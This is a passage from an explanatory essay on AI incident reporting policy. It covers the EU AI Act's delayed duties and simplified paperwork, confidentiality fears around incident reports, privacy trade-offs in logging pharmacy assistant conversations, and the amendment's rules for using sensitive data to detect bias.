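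Companies object that these duties cost too much, particularly for small firms. The EU accepted part of this argument. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one reason for the postponement was to give companies the technical standards and guidelines before they must comply. Without clear standards, a company might well spend money on documents that help no one find a failure. Orrick notes that the amendment also lets more medium-sized companies use simplified paperwork.

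But until the duties begin, patients and job applicants bear more of the risk of undetected errors, and developers go without reports that might have improved their products. Judging by the medical device rules, lawmakers should worry about the burden on whoever fills in the report as well as on the developer. A button that sends the scan's settings and the model version automatically would probably produce more reports than a long form.

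Both sides have reasonable concerns about confidentiality. A hospital that reports an error may fear a lawsuit, and a developer may fear that a report will reveal its methods. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Laws can reduce some of these fears. According to act legal, the Commission states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and California exempts incident reports from its public records law. Secrecy is harder to defend when it prevents anyone outside the company from checking a claim about safety. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups argued that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify it.

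Users have the most to lose from careless collection. If a pharmacy keeps every conversation for six months in case of an incident, a thief could steal thousands of families' medical questions, a court could demand them, or a curious employee could read them. Most of those families will never have had a problem with the assistant. A pharmacy can avoid much of this risk by logging only the time, the language, the model version and whether an age reached the search, and saving the full conversation only when a customer or pharmacist flags it. But failures that nobody flags will then leave little to investigate.

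The amended AI Act takes a similar approach to a narrower problem. Checking whether a system works worse for people of a certain ethnicity or with a certain disability can require the kind of data that the GDPR protects most strictly. According to Orrick, the amendment allows more companies to use such data to detect and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary. They must first consider using synthetic or less sensitive data. If they do use the sensitive data, they must replace names with pseudonyms, restrict access and onward sharing, and delete the data promptly. The amendment doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias, so it mainly helps developers who already suspect a problem.
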